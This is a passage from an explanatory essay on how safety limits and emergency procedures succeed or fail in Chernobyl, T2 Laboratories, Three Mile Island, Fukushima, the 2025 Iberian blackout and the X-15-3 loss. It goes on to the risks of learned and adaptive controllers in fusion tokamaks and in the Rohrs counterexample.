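Dyatlov argued that the missing control rods hardly mattered. The rules allowed a margin of 15 rods and the crew went down to 8, so they were responsible for only seven. According to a 1993 paper he cited, 25 rods change the total effect of steam by 0.5%, so seven would change it by 0.14%, compared with an existing effect of 2.5 to 3%. If the relationship is roughly linear, he was right, and obeying the rule would have left the void feedback almost as strong. But his argument ignores how the margin affected the shutdown. In the calculations, a shutdown weakly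 reduced reactivity with a margin of 15 rods but increased it for eight seconds with a margin of 7. Dyatlov blamed this on the design of the rods, with good reason, but the seven missing rods may still have determined whether the shutdown button stopped the reactor or blew it up.

Dyatlov said he had chosen the 700 MW figure himself because an earlier item on the programme needed plenty of steam to test some safety valves. It was never a safety limit, and INSAG agreed that no such limit existed. Dyatlov added that the reactor could have exploded at 700 MW too. The Shteynberg commission thought the accident might not have happened at that level, though nobody had done the studies to check. Dyatlov believed the reactor was most dangerous below roughly 40% of full power, or about 1,280 MW. If he was right, the rules needed a minimum power level, and 700 MW may have been too low.

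Dyatlov also disputed INSAG's view that the water had begun to boil at or near the bottom of the core, which would have made the reactor especially sensitive. He calculated that boiling started near the top. The Soviet commission's report, printed in the same volume as INSAG's, also places the steam only in the upper part of the core, so Dyatlov was probably right.

His main claim was that the shutdown caused the explosion and did not merely worsen a surge already under way. He remembered a quiet control room and an operator pressing the button because the work was finished. The recordings largely support him, since they show nothing that called for action before 1:23:40. But they cannot prove why the operator pressed the button, and the Shteynberg commission could not establish the reason.

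In the 1991 article, Dyatlov had gone further and called the design the "sole reason" for the accident. This is too strong, since he admitted in the same article that the crew had overlooked the falling margin. They also decided to carry on at 200 MW with so few rods in the core, although they had no way to know how much depended on that decision.

### What nobody knew and what some people knew

Some of the danger was unknown to everyone. The Shteynberg commission found no calculations or measurements of the void coefficient below half power. Computer models good enough to simulate an RBMK in three dimensions appeared only shortly before the accident. The original safety analysis wrongly predicted that if the reactor lost its cooling water, reactivity would rise to +2β and then turn negative, shutting the reactor down, whereas later calculations gave +5β.

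Much of the rest was known, but not to the operators. Engineers had been measuring positive void coefficients since the 1970s. After an accident at the Leningrad station in 1975, a commission recommended lowering the coefficient, changing the rods and adding a faster shutdown system, according to Dyatlov. A 1980 study by the RBMK designers' institute reported that a smaller margin made the void feedback more positive. This suggests that the designers knew of the effect, at least in outline, although Dyatlov wrote in 1995 that they had not.

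The fault in the rods came to light in late 1983, during the first start-ups of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of Chernobyl's Unit 4. That December, the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the scientific side of the RBMK, warned that shutting down a reactor after a drop in power might add reactivity, and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It called for redesigned rods and, until they were ready, a limit on how many rods operators could fully withdraw.

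The designers' institute responded to the problem in February 1984 with a letter, which the history website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in translation. The institute wrote that lowering 24 emergency rods together had added only 0.03β of reactivity, and that the effect had never appeared when all the rods moved at once, because some were always partly inserted. It called the effect a known phenomenon and proposed that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of the 211 rods and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. The mailing list included the head of the Chernobyl plant.

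Nobody put the proposed limit into the operating instructions. According to INSAG, people widely believed that the conditions in which the effect would matter could never arise. The limit might not have been enough anyway. The Shteynberg commission calculated that a crew could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods, well below the existing minimum of 15.

The designers knew that the rods could add reactivity but had not worked out how much they could add in a core full of xenon at low power. Dyatlov suspected this in 1991, when he wrote that the designers could not have had a clear notion of the danger, because otherwise their inaction would make no sense. The operators understood even less. They knew of a minimum number of rods but had been given the wrong reason for it.

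### What changed afterwards

The Soviet authorities announced the main changes within about six weeks. World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* lists the modifications that all operating RBMKs in the former Soviet Union eventually received:

- 80 to 90 extra fixed absorbers, with richer fuel to make up for the neutrons they absorb. These brought the total effect of steam down from about +5β to about +β.
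- New control rods that leave no column of water at the bottom of the core.
- Faster insertion, in 12 seconds instead of 18.
- A separate fast shutdown system, whose 24 rods remove at least 2β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds. Tests at Ignalina and Leningrad in 1987 and 1988 confirmed this.

None of these changes relies on an operator following a rule during a shift. The absorbers and richer fuel weaken the feedback, and the new rods reduce reactivity from any starting position. But the changes still depend on management. INSAG warned that the benefit of the richer fuel would disappear if plants used it to keep each load in the reactor longer. Plants had created the original problem by removing absorbers to save fuel.

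The rules also changed. The normal margin rose to between 43 and 48 rods, and the margin at which operators had to shut the reactor down rose from 15 to 30. Steady operation below 700 MW was forbidden, which many people thought had already been the case. Crews were also forbidden to bypass the emergency protection while the reactor was at power. These rules still depend on people obeying them, although a two-key lock makes the bypass rule harder to break and a new numerical display in the control room shows operators the current margin.

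### Four conditions for a limit to protect

Chernobyl and LaSalle failed in different ways, and comparing them suggests four conditions a limit must meet. The list does not come from either investigation.

1. The limit has to enclose the danger. A margin of 15 rods left the void feedback nearly as strong as a margin of 8 did, and no limit at all covered low power. LaSalle was within its approved stability limit when its power began to swing.
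2. Someone or something has to measure the limited variable in time. Chernobyl's computer took minutes to calculate a margin that decided what would happen in seconds. LaSalle's recorders were too slow as well.
3. Whoever operates the plant has to obey the limit. The Chernobyl crew went below 15 rods, probably without knowing it. LaSalle's crew had no such rule to break.
4. The prescribed recovery has to work in the state the plant has actually reached. At LaSalle, restarting a pump would have made things worse, but the automatic shutdown worked. At Chernobyl, the shutdown was the dangerous step.

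Better instruments and training can help operators take measurements and obey limits. But to know whether a limit is in the right place, and whether the recovery will work beyond it, someone has to study how the plant behaves there.

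## Can a procedure guard against a hazard nobody has identified?

Nobody can study every condition a plant might reach, so some dangerous conditions stay undiscovered until a plant enters them. Some kinds of written limit, but not all, can still keep a plant out of such conditions.

### Forbidding and allowing

A *forbidding limit* prohibits conditions that people know to be dangerous and permits all others, while an *allowing limit* permits only conditions that someone has shown to be safe.

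Suppose engineers have run a chemical process safely between 100 and 150 degrees, and know that the product catches fire above 300. The rule "stay below 300" permits 200 degrees, which nobody has tried. The rule "stay between 100 and 150" is an allowing limit, which permits only the range already shown to be safe. If a reaction nobody knows about starts at 180 degrees, only the allowing limit keeps the plant away from it. At Chernobyl, no rule restricted running at low power, and nobody had studied how steam affected the reactor at that level. Under an allowing limit, the lack of studies would have been a reason not to run at low power.

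Limits that permit only specified conditions also rule out many harmless ones that owners would like to use. Test pilots deal with this problem by widening a new aircraft's limits in small steps. They fly a little faster than before, check the measurements, and only then go faster again.

A more serious weakness of an allowing limit is that it covers only the variables its designers thought of. The rule "stay between 100 and 150" does not cover tank size. If all the safe runs used a small tank, running a large one at 140 degrees satisfies the rule even though nobody has tried it. The Caorso reactor similarly became unstable inside the permitted part of a map that showed only power and flow. Testing every combination is rarely possible, because ten settings per variable give 100 combinations for two variables and a million for six.

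A limit also governs only where people take the plant. A fault can carry it somewhere else.

### T2 Laboratories, 19 December 2007

T2 Laboratories, a twelve-person company in Jacksonville, Florida, had both problems. It made a fuel additive called MCMT in a 2,450-gallon (about 9,300-litre) steel reactor. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes the recipe.

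An operator filled the reactor with an ingredient called MCPD and a solvent called diglyme, and a colleague added blocks of sodium metal by hand. The operator heated the mixture until the sodium melted at about 210°F (99°C), then started the mixer. The sodium and MCPD reacted and gave off heat. At 300°F (149°C) the operator turned off the heater, because the reaction could now warm the mixture without it. At 360°F (182°C) the operator started the cooling system, which injected water into a jacket around the reactor, where the water boiled away.

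Chemical reactions generally go faster as they get hotter, so the heat from this one could speed it up further. The reactor was under control only while the water removed heat at least as fast as the reaction produced it.

At 1:23 p.m. on 19 December, during the 175th batch, the operator had someone phone the owners about a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor burst with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32. The Board ruled out the other possible causes and concluded that the cooling system had failed, though it could not tell which part. T2 had no backup water supply ready for use and ran its cooling equipment until it broke.

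The Board then had a laboratory test the recipe in sealed containers. The intended reaction appeared at about 350°F. Above 390°F, the sodium also began to react with the solvent. This second reaction raised the pressure by 32,000 pounds per square inch per minute and burst the containers. The owner who developed the recipe had made about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor and reported that none had gone above 380°F, ten degrees below the temperature at which the unknown second reaction began.

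An allowing limit of 380°F would therefore have been set at the right temperature, but it would not have helped much, because the operator would have had to respond by cooling the reactor, and the cooling had failed. To work, the limit had to apply earlier, to something T2 still controlled. T2 could, for example, have refused to start a batch unless a second water supply was ready.

Better protection against the reaction T2 knew about would probably have saved the reactor. The reactor had a disk designed to burst and release excess pressure. Employees said it was set to burst at 400 pounds per square inch, and the owner had sized it for the hydrogen made in normal operation. The Board found that once the second reaction began, a disk of any size with that setting was unlikely to save the reactor. A disk of the same size set at 75 pounds would probably have burst during the first reaction.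 The liquids would then have boiled off and carried the heat away before the second reaction could start.

T2's tests did not cover the effect of reactor size. A reactor makes heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. The production reactor had about 9,300 times the volume of the one-litre test reactor. If the two had the same shape, the larger one had about 21 times less surface per litre, since 21 is roughly the cube root of 9,300. The small reactor sometimes needed heating and never needed cooling. In 2005 T2 made its batches a third larger, and the Board found no record of any new analysis.

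T2 had completed 174 batches without an explosion, though three of the first ten had overheated unexpectedly. The owners changed the recipe each time instead of finding the cause, and after the eleventh batch they told investors that the plant had started up successfully. The safe batches that followed were weak evidence that the process was safe. If each of the 133 completed batches of the larger size had a 1% chance of exploding, there was a 26% chance (0.99¹³³) that none would. At that risk and three batches a week, an explosion would probably destroy the plant within a year.

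The hazard was unidentified only in the sense that T2 had not looked for it. A design consultant had told the company to carry out a formal hazard study, which the Board thought would probably have led to the right tests. The Board found no evidence that T2 did one. The law did not require it, because federal rules on hazard studies applied only to listed chemicals and to large quantities of flammable liquid, and T2's mixture was neither. Like a forbidding limit, those rules restricted a list of known dangers and left everything else unrestricted. In an earlier survey of 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals, the Board had found that more than half involved chemicals the federal rules did not cover.

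### Procedures that do not need the cause

Once a plant has left the conditions its designers studied, limits can no longer protect it, and the crew needs instructions that work even if they don't know what has happened. American reactor crews got such instructions after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979.

Before then, workers had to diagnose the cause of an accident to find out which procedure to follow, as Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. One gauge made it look as if the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan describes an event that began almost identically eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse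 plant in Ohio, where he was the shift supervisor. The crew took about twenty minutes to understand the problem and shut off the leak, but their reactor had been running at only 9% power.

The new *symptom-based procedures* start from what the gauges show. They assume that accidents have countless causes but can damage the fuel in only a few ways. The chain reaction may continue when it should have stopped, or the core may lose its water or its means of removing heat. The crew checks a short list of the functions that prevent these failures, in order of urgency. In one widely used set of procedures, the crew must restore cooling immediately if thermometers at the top of the core read above 1,200°F (649°C), whether the water left through a broken pipe, a stuck valve or some route nobody had foreseen.

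Operators still diagnose the situation. According to the IAEA, they follow a predefined logical process to choose a procedure for it. The checks on basic functions act as a backstop if they choose the wrong one.

There is little evidence of how much this helped. The NRC's *Task I.C* estimates that better procedures of all kinds would reduce core melts in pressurised water reactors from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 years of operation. But the estimate assumes that the procedures would cut human error by 30%, so it is not evidence that they did.

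A simulator study is more informative. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) analysed 38 cases in which crews from two American plants handled emergencies chosen to be confusing. In some, water from the reactor leaked into a separate cooling system. In others, the plant lost the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, while a relief valve leaked.

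The written steps did not fully fit any of these emergencies. One plant had a procedure for the exact leak the crews faced, but some crews could not reach it by following the instructions, because the route to it depended on the order in which symptoms appeared. In another case, crews restored the lost water supply and then returned to a procedure that included steps that would have undone this. Most crews noticed those steps and skipped them.

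In each emergency, at least one crew, or roughly 10%, failed to identify the fault. Roth and colleagues judged that the procedures would still have led these crews to actions that prevented serious core damage, as symptom-based procedures are meant to do, though only after conditions had become much worse. However, instructors had programmed the faults into a simulator, which cannot reproduce physics its programmers don't know about. The study therefore tested procedures against unfamiliar combinations of known faults and is weaker evidence about unknown ones.

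### Fukushima

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011 left operators unable to see most of the symptoms. After an earthquake, the reactors shut down automatically, as designed. A tsunami more than twice as high as the plant was built to withstand then flooded its electrical equipment. Units 1 and 2 lost their batteries as well as their main power, so most of the gauges in their control room stopped working.

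A crew cannot follow a procedure that begins with an instrument reading if the instruments have no power. When this happened at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, workers collected car batteries and wired them to the instruments. That evening, heat caused the restored gauge at Unit 1 to show water above the top of the fuel when the fuel was already uncovered. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission reported in 2012 that the manual for severe accidents had sections missing from its diagrams, and that workers were reading it by torchlight.

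The same tsunami flooded Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres away, and knocked out cooling at three of its four reactors. Daini kept one outside power line, and its crews could still read their instruments. Workers laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand in little more than a day to reconnect the pumps, and all four reactors reached cold shutdown within four days. They had no procedure for this, but they knew which function they had to restore and could work out from the instrument readings how long they had.

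Symptom-based procedures therefore also protect against unforeseen causes, provided that the instruments survive and something can still restore the function. They also depend on the designers having chosen the right functions to monitor. Europe's power grid had similar emergency plans, which disconnected customers when a particular symptom appeared, but in 2025 that was the wrong symptom to monitor.

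### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity in the first European blackout caused by voltage that was too high. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel presented its findings in a briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

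Grid operators hold voltage down with equipment that absorbs *reactive power*, the energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. Long power lines produce reactive power, and when they carry little electricity they produce more than they use, so the voltage rises. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb the excess.

Under the Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A hypothetical plant making 100 megawatts and absorbing 20 units of reactive power would absorb only 12 units when its output fell to 60 megawatts. If the voltage got too high, a plant's protective equipment disconnected it, and it then absorbed nothing. This raised the voltage further, causing other plants to disconnect. The lost generation also left some lines more lightly loaded,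 which raised the voltage again.

According to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the final report, power on the grid twice began to oscillate in the half hour before the collapse. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines, as their agreed procedure required. These steps stopped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, describes the procedure as continually updated.

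At 12:32 the voltage on the main network was below 420 kilovolts, within both the Spanish limit and the stricter European one. Then large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and the voltage started to rise.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz |
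| 12:33:17–18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnected in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected |

The feedback explains the overall pattern better than the individual steps. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the 928-megawatt group disconnected.

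Several rules were in force, but they were poorly coordinated. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, compared with 420 kV elsewhere in Europe. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Plants could therefore be free to disconnect while the grid was still within its permitted voltage range. Some plants disconnected at even lower voltages than the rules allowed. Large conventional generators had to match their assigned reactive power at least 75% of the time, but no rule set how quickly they had to respond to a change, and those that missed the target paid no penalty.

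A lower maximum voltage would have left more margin, but it could not have revealed the danger at 12:32, when the voltage was below 420 kV. The danger then depended on how much more reactive power the grid could quickly absorb. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve could have prevented the collapse. Only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected, partly because operators had switched some off when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. Operators had to reconnect them manually and did not have time.

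The automatic emergency plans worked as designed but failed to stop the cascade. They disconnected customers when the grid's frequency fell, which is usually a sign of too little generation, but by then it was well under way. Disconnecting customers can also raise the voltage further because the lines then carry less electricity.

Even the scale that European operators use to classify incidents missed the fault. An extract from the final report, reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), shows that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so it recorded none, although it did record the blackout.

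### How unforeseen was it?

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the blackout the first of its kind. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, argues that the conditions were difficult but should not have been unexpected. High voltage is a familiar problem on sunny days with little demand on the main network. Red Eléctrica had already noticed that renewable plants were not helping to control voltage, and was waiting for regulators to approve a rule change.

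*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, goes further. It reports that Spain had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits before, and that high voltage had often disconnected generators and customers. On 28 April, fewer large generators were scheduled to control voltage than on any other day that year. Two power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review and had an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator. But UKERC independently reached a similar view, and the final report found that the causes resembled those of a 2024 grid failure in south-east Europe.

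People therefore knew about the individual hazards but did not foresee the speed and scale of the cascade. Such surprises are common, and a long-running debate about rules depends on whether anyone can prevent them.

### Can any rulebook keep up?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will always surprise the people who write their rules. These systems are both *complex* and *tightly coupled*. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly causes the next, with little slack for anyone to intervene. When a system is both, small failures will occasionally combine into an accident that nobody predicted, and adding safety devices creates new ways for parts to interact.

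Perrow also thought that such systems need to be managed in two contradictory ways, and that an organisation cannot fully do both. Because the systems are tightly coupled, there is no time to discuss what to do, so operators need strict, rehearsed instructions from the centre. But the systems are also complex, so those instructions may not fit the situation, and operators need the freedom to decide on the spot.

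The Iberian blackout fits this argument well, since a procedure that fixed one problem made another worse. T2 fits it poorly, because only one cooling system failed, on one tank, and ordinary tests would have shown what would happen. Perrow's theory explains why people can miss some hazards even after a careful search, so it does not excuse people who never searched.

Researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations run complex and dangerous systems with very few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Crews worked under a strict hierarchy and detailed procedures, but when the pace rose, whoever had the relevant skill made the decisions, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Constant practice let crews switch between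 the two ways of working, which weakens Perrow's claim that an organisation must choose one.

Carrier crews, however, practise the same operation thousands of times and get immediate feedback when something goes wrong. The designers of a reactor or a national grid get very little practice with its worst accidents. Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of dangerous near misses behind an apparently excellent record and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better. Nancy Leveson and colleagues (2009) objected to both sides. They pointed out that engineers can change the coupling itself, as air traffic control does by keeping aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. This seems the most useful reply to Perrow, because it does not require anyone to predict the next surprise.

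Andrew Hale and David Borys, in *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (2013), reviewed research on how people use safety rules and described two models. In one, experts write rules in advance to constrain fallible workers, and any departure is a violation to prevent. In the other, rules support skilled people, who have to adapt them because no rule covers every situation. Hale and Borys thought organisations needed elements of both, with a system for reporting rules that don't fit and changing them.

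Their constraint model suits hazards that experts understand and workers cannot see, such as Chernobyl's missing control rods. The support model depends on workers having real skill. T2's operators had plenty of freedom and relied on an owner to handle emergencies, but neither owner had worked with reactive chemicals before. An earlier version of T2's procedures included an instruction to open the water supply fully if the cooling failed, but the version in use that day omitted it.

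### How much came from improvising?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often crews fix problems without relying on procedures, because these fixes rarely lead to accident reports. The closest evidence is a simulator study by Roth and colleagues, in which most crews found and dealt with faults before the procedures told them to. In those emergencies, improvising gained time and safety margin, but the procedures would have protected the reactor core anyway.

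At Fukushima Daini improvising did much more, because no procedure covered the repair, but the workers had more than a day to work. T2's owner had only a few minutes. He went to look at the reactor, warned an employee to get away, and returned to the control room, where the explosion killed him. In Spain, operators had made more than a hundred manual switching operations affecting voltage that morning, and EPRI warns that so many can make it harder to track the state of the grid. The cascade then disconnected more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds, too fast for anyone to work out a response.

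## What changes when the controller has learned its behaviour?

A learned controller could at least have kept pace with the Spanish cascade. A trained network on EXL-50U, an experimental fusion machine in China, can send new commands every thousandth of a second. But the network must already have the right response when an emergency starts, whereas the workers at Fukushima Daini could work one out during theirs.

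A human operator who reads "stay below 300 degrees" may know what the rule protects, and can phone a colleague if it doesn't seem to fit the situation. A network that turns readings into valve positions does not take the written rule as an input. Designers can instead penalise it during training for crossing the limit, or add equipment that blocks commands that would exceed it.

### Outside the training data

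Training shapes a controller's behaviour only in the conditions it meets in training. Suppose the data covers temperatures 0, 1 and 2 degrees above target, and the right settings for the cooling valve are 0, 1 and 2. If x is the number of degrees above target and u is the valve setting, the formula u = x fits perfectly, but so does u = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2). The data gives no reason to choose one over the other, yet at 4 degrees above target the first gives a setting of 4 and the second gives 28. A network will still produce a command at 4 degrees, and it won't stop and signal for help unless its designers add a separate test for unfamiliar readings.

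Researchers have tested this problem on fusion machines, where a small disturbance can strongly reinforce itself. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. A vertically stretched plasma keeps its heat better, but if it moves slightly up or down, the magnetic forces push it further the same way. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 runs on that machine ended with a sudden loss of the plasma. Vertical movement accounted for 77% of the identified causes.

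Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a network in a simulator and then ran it on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). The network took in 90 measurements and adjusted 19 magnets, according to Axios' *This AI can control the fuel for fusion energy* (2022). The simulator represented some plasma conditions poorly, so the team ended a simulated run early and deducted points if the plasma entered one of them. This taught the network to avoid the simulator's weaknesses, but only the ones the team already knew about.

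Other designs can leave the fastest instability to a separate controller. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network for an American tokamak that converts raw sensor readings directly into magnet commands. An additional fast controller can control the plasma's vertical position, and researchers can switch it off during an experiment.

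Differences between the simulator and the machine still cause errors. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), a network controlled how fast different parts of the plasma rotated. On the real machine it followed its targets but was always off by some amount. The researchers traced much of the difference in its behaviour to the use of one program to estimate the plasma's rotation in simulation and another on the machine.

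Xing and colleagues handled mismatches by adding an integral term, like the Ki term in a PID controller, which strengthens the correction for as long as an error remains. Their network held the plasma steady in more than ten runs on EXL-50U. In seven representative runs, the average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as with the usual PID controller, and the coils did less work.

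### When the simulator is learned too

Some teams train controllers inside a simulator that is a neural network fitted to recorded data. Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Forecasting to Feedback*, tested how well this works. They recorded up to 5,000 runs of a physics simulator of EXL-50U and trained networks on them to predict what the plasma would do next. They then trained controllers inside these predictors and tested the controllers in the physics simulator.

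One dataset kept the plasma's physical properties and target current fixed, and the others varied one or both. Increasing that first dataset from 500 to 5,000 runs cut the predictor's error in familiar conditions from 0.345 to 0.135, but raised it slightly in unfamiliar ones, from 0.960 to 1.060.

| What the training data varied | Average prediction error | Test runs completed, out of 6 | Average share of run completed |
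|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.829 | 4 | 88.5% |
| Plasma properties | 0.708 | 5 | 99.0% |
| Target current | 0.654 | 5 | 94.7% |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 | 90.5% |

Varying both gave by far the best predictions, yet one run with the resulting controller lasted only 43% of the planned time. A newly trained controller can take the plasma into conditions that the recorded runs seldom reached, so predicting the recordings accurately doesn't guarantee good control. Shi and colleagues trained only one controller of each kind, so the ranking of the three wider datasets may be due to chance.

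A similar problem had already occurred on the real machine, where the plasma drifted in one run after a learned controller took over from the PID controller at 1.6 seconds. EXL-50U has voltage and current limits, interlocks and a conventional fallback controller for such cases.

### Running close to the limit

Training can also make an error in a limit matter more. Suppose a reactor is more profitable the hotter it runs, and analysts think it becomes dangerous at 205 degrees when the true figure is 200. A crew that has always run it at 180 will never discover the mistake, but a program trained with a higher score for each extra degree will settle at about 204, which is already dangerous.

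The same problem can arise in fusion. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) rewarded a controller for raising the plasma's pressure as long as the predicted risk of an instability stayed below a threshold. According to NEI Magazine's *Researchers use AI to stabilise nuclear fusion reactions*, the prediction came from a network built from past experiments. If that network underestimated the risk at some high pressure, training would steer the controller towards that pressure.

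In the 1960s, Honeywell's MH-96, a controller designed to run at the edge of instability, flew on only the third American X-15 rocket plane, X-15-3. The MH-96 adjusted its own *gain*, the number that multiplies the error to give the size of the correction, but it was not a trained network. In thin air the tail surfaces have little effect, so the controller needs a high gain. In denser air the same gain makes the controller overcorrect, and the aircraft starts to oscillate.

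*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) describes how the MH-96 chose its gain. A filter picked out swings in the controller's output at the frequency where instability would appear. The MH-96 lowered the gain when these swings exceeded a set threshold and raised it otherwise. The gain therefore rose until the aircraft was about to oscillate.

The MH-96, the adaptive controller on one of the three X-15 aircraft, mostly worked well. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights and rates it above the fixed controllers on the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. The MH-96 also handled failed electronic parts so well that pilots generally didn't notice the failures.

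But on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The controller had commanded faster movements than the tail could make, and the resulting large signals masked the swings that the gain circuit was monitoring. The circuit's rule was meant to keep the aircraft stable, but it relied only on the size of one filtered signal, so the circuit raised the gain and made the aircraft less stable.

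### The loss of X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew X-15-3 to about 266,000 feet (81 kilometres). Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | X-15-3 dropped from a B-52 bomber and ignited its rocket |
| 10:31:07 | A motor in one of the experiments began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system |
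| 10:31:40 | Adams began a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, and the nose started drifting to the right |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switched to manual control of the small steering rockets |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reported a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 began driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft began to break up |

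Adams died in the X-15 accident. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) described it as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

Dydek and colleagues focused their explanation on the adaptive controller. They simulated the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading and later went into a spin, and the MH-96's gain began to oscillate. They concluded that the fault had changed the aircraft too much for the MH-96 to adapt. When they replaced it with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft completed its flight.

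They assumed the 80% figure and had no recorded data from the flight. The real aircraft came out of its spin, but their simulated one never did. They claimed that a modern controller would have made every X-15 flight safe, which is far more than one simulated fault can show. They wrote more cautiously in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) about how the controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

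*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) examined the electrical, control and instrument failures together, using reconstructed flight data. In NASA's account, the accident began with the arcing motor, because nobody had required tests of the experiment's equipment under flight conditions. The disturbance lasted almost three minutes and left Adams without reliable control. His instruments were showing faults, but ground controllers kept telling him he looked "real good". Orr and colleagues think he would very likely have survived if the mission had been aborted.

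NASA still considers the MH-96 an important factor in the accident. Its design let the electrical fault interfere with Adams's control, and its oscillations broke up the aircraft after the spin had ended. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, but he forgot under an extremely high workload. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

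NASA's explanation has better evidence and is consistent with the recovery from the spin. It also makes the accident harder to blame on adaptation alone. But the aircraft might have been recoverable for a short time after the spin, and the controller prevented that recovery.

### The Rohrs counterexample

By the 1970s, theorists had proved that some adaptive controllers would work well, as *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) recounts. The proofs assumed that the designer's model had the right form and only its numbers were uncertain. In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that a small omission from the model could make such a controller unstable.

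The simplified plant had an input u and an output y, related by dy/dt = −y + 2u. The controller set u = −Ky + Lr, where r is the target and K and L are gains that it adjusts as it runs. Together, these give dy/dt = −(1 + 2K)y + 2Lr. In this model, disturbances die away faster as K rises, and no positive value of K makes the system unstable.

Real plants also have small lags, for example while a valve moves. Rohrs and colleagues added a lag that settles about fifteen times faster than the rest of the plant, and left it out of the controller's design. Whether disturbances die away now depends on the roots of s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K = 0. They do so only while 229 + 458K is less than 31 × 259, so the plant becomes unstable when K passes about 17. At that point, the correction for a swing repeating 2.6 times a second arrives half a cycle late, so it strengthens the swing instead of cancelling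 it. LaSalle's water flow had a similar problem.

The ideal value of K was only 1, but the controller's rule for adjusting K pushed it up to 17. The rule was dK/dt = γey, where γ is a positive constant and e is y minus the desired output m. Since y = m + e, the product ey equals em + e². If m is constant and a small vibration keeps disturbing the measurement, the em term cancels only part of the e² term on average. Because e² is never negative, K rises slowly for as long as the vibration lasts. The output may look fine for a long time before K passes 17 and the swings grow.

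An engineer who tested this plant with K at 1 would have correctly found it stable, but that result would no longer apply once the controller had adjusted itself. A network that keeps learning after approval carries the same risk.

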